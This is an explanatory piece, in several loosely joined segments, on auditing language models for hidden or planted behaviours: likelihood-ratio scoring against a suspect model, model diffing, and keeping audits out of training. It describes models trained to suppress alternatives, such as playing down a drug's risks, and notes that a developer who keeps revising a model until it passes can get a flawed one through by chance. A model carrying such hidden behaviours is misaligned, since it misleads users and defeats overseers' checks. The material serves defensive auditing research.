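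$$s(y) = \ln p_{\text{normal}}(y) - \ln p_{\text{suspect}}(y)$$

Suppose the normal model gives a PyTorch answer a probability of 0.6 and a JAX answer 0.1, while the suspect model gives them 0.001 and 0.9. PyTorch scores 6.4 and JAX scores −2.2, so the omitted tool ranks first. The score needs a minimum probability for continuations, because nonsense with probabilities of 0.0001 under the normal model and 0.0000001 under the suspect would score 6.9, more than PyTorch.

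In the experiment, the combined method used PyTorch 2.85 times as often as Mistral did alone. This is encouraging, but the post doesn't report the same test with an unmodified Qwen, so some of the increase may come from ordinary differences between two companies' models. The author calls the work a proof of concept and warns that the method is slow and can't find the questions that trigger an omission. For everyday protection, the post suggests having another model review each answer.

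### Keeping the audit out of training

A developer can avoid the incentive problem by never using the audit as a reward. In its documentation for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic refers to the similar practice of not training on a model's chain of thought. The purpose of both is to keep a source of evidence from becoming a training target.

A developer who keeps adjusting a model until it passes the audit can end up with a flawed model that passes by luck, even if the audit isn't part of the reward. Suppose a flawed model has a 5% chance of passing. If the developer audits 20 independent versions, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. It would help to keep a second set of questions that the developer never sees, use it once on the final model, and publish the number of versions audited.

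None of this stops ordinary reinforcement learning from removing alternatives. The developer has to save the model before each stage of post-training and record its raw probabilities on a fixed set of texts so that an auditor can later see which alternatives disappeared and when.

### When there is no clean reference

Comparing a model with a reference model can reveal an unwanted behaviour only if the reference model lacks it. OpenAI notes that its own research on comparing models requires two closely related models, one with the unwanted behaviour and one without. If a false belief comes from the pretraining data, the base model has it too, and subtracting one model from the other removes the evidence. A model from another company may share the belief if it learned from the same websites.

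*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a 2026 conference paper, offers a partial substitute when no base model is available. It uses a reference with a safety prompt and amplifies the differences in logits. This revealed tokens that training had made too unlikely to appear in normal sampling. But a prompt can only bring out what the model still represents, and the test models had known, deliberately planted behaviours. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) argues that such models are unrealistically easy to detect because their extra training covers a single subject.

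An auditor with neither a reference nor a substitute can still test calibration on questions with known answers. This can show that a model is overconfident in general, but it won't reveal a suppressed alternative on one subject. A record with No at 0.88 and Yes at 0.12 could come from a model that learned the pharmacology, from one whose training sharpened all its distributions, or from one that somebody trained to play down a single drug's risks. Talaei and colleagues also point out that some hidden behaviours can be planted so that they are provably undetectable.
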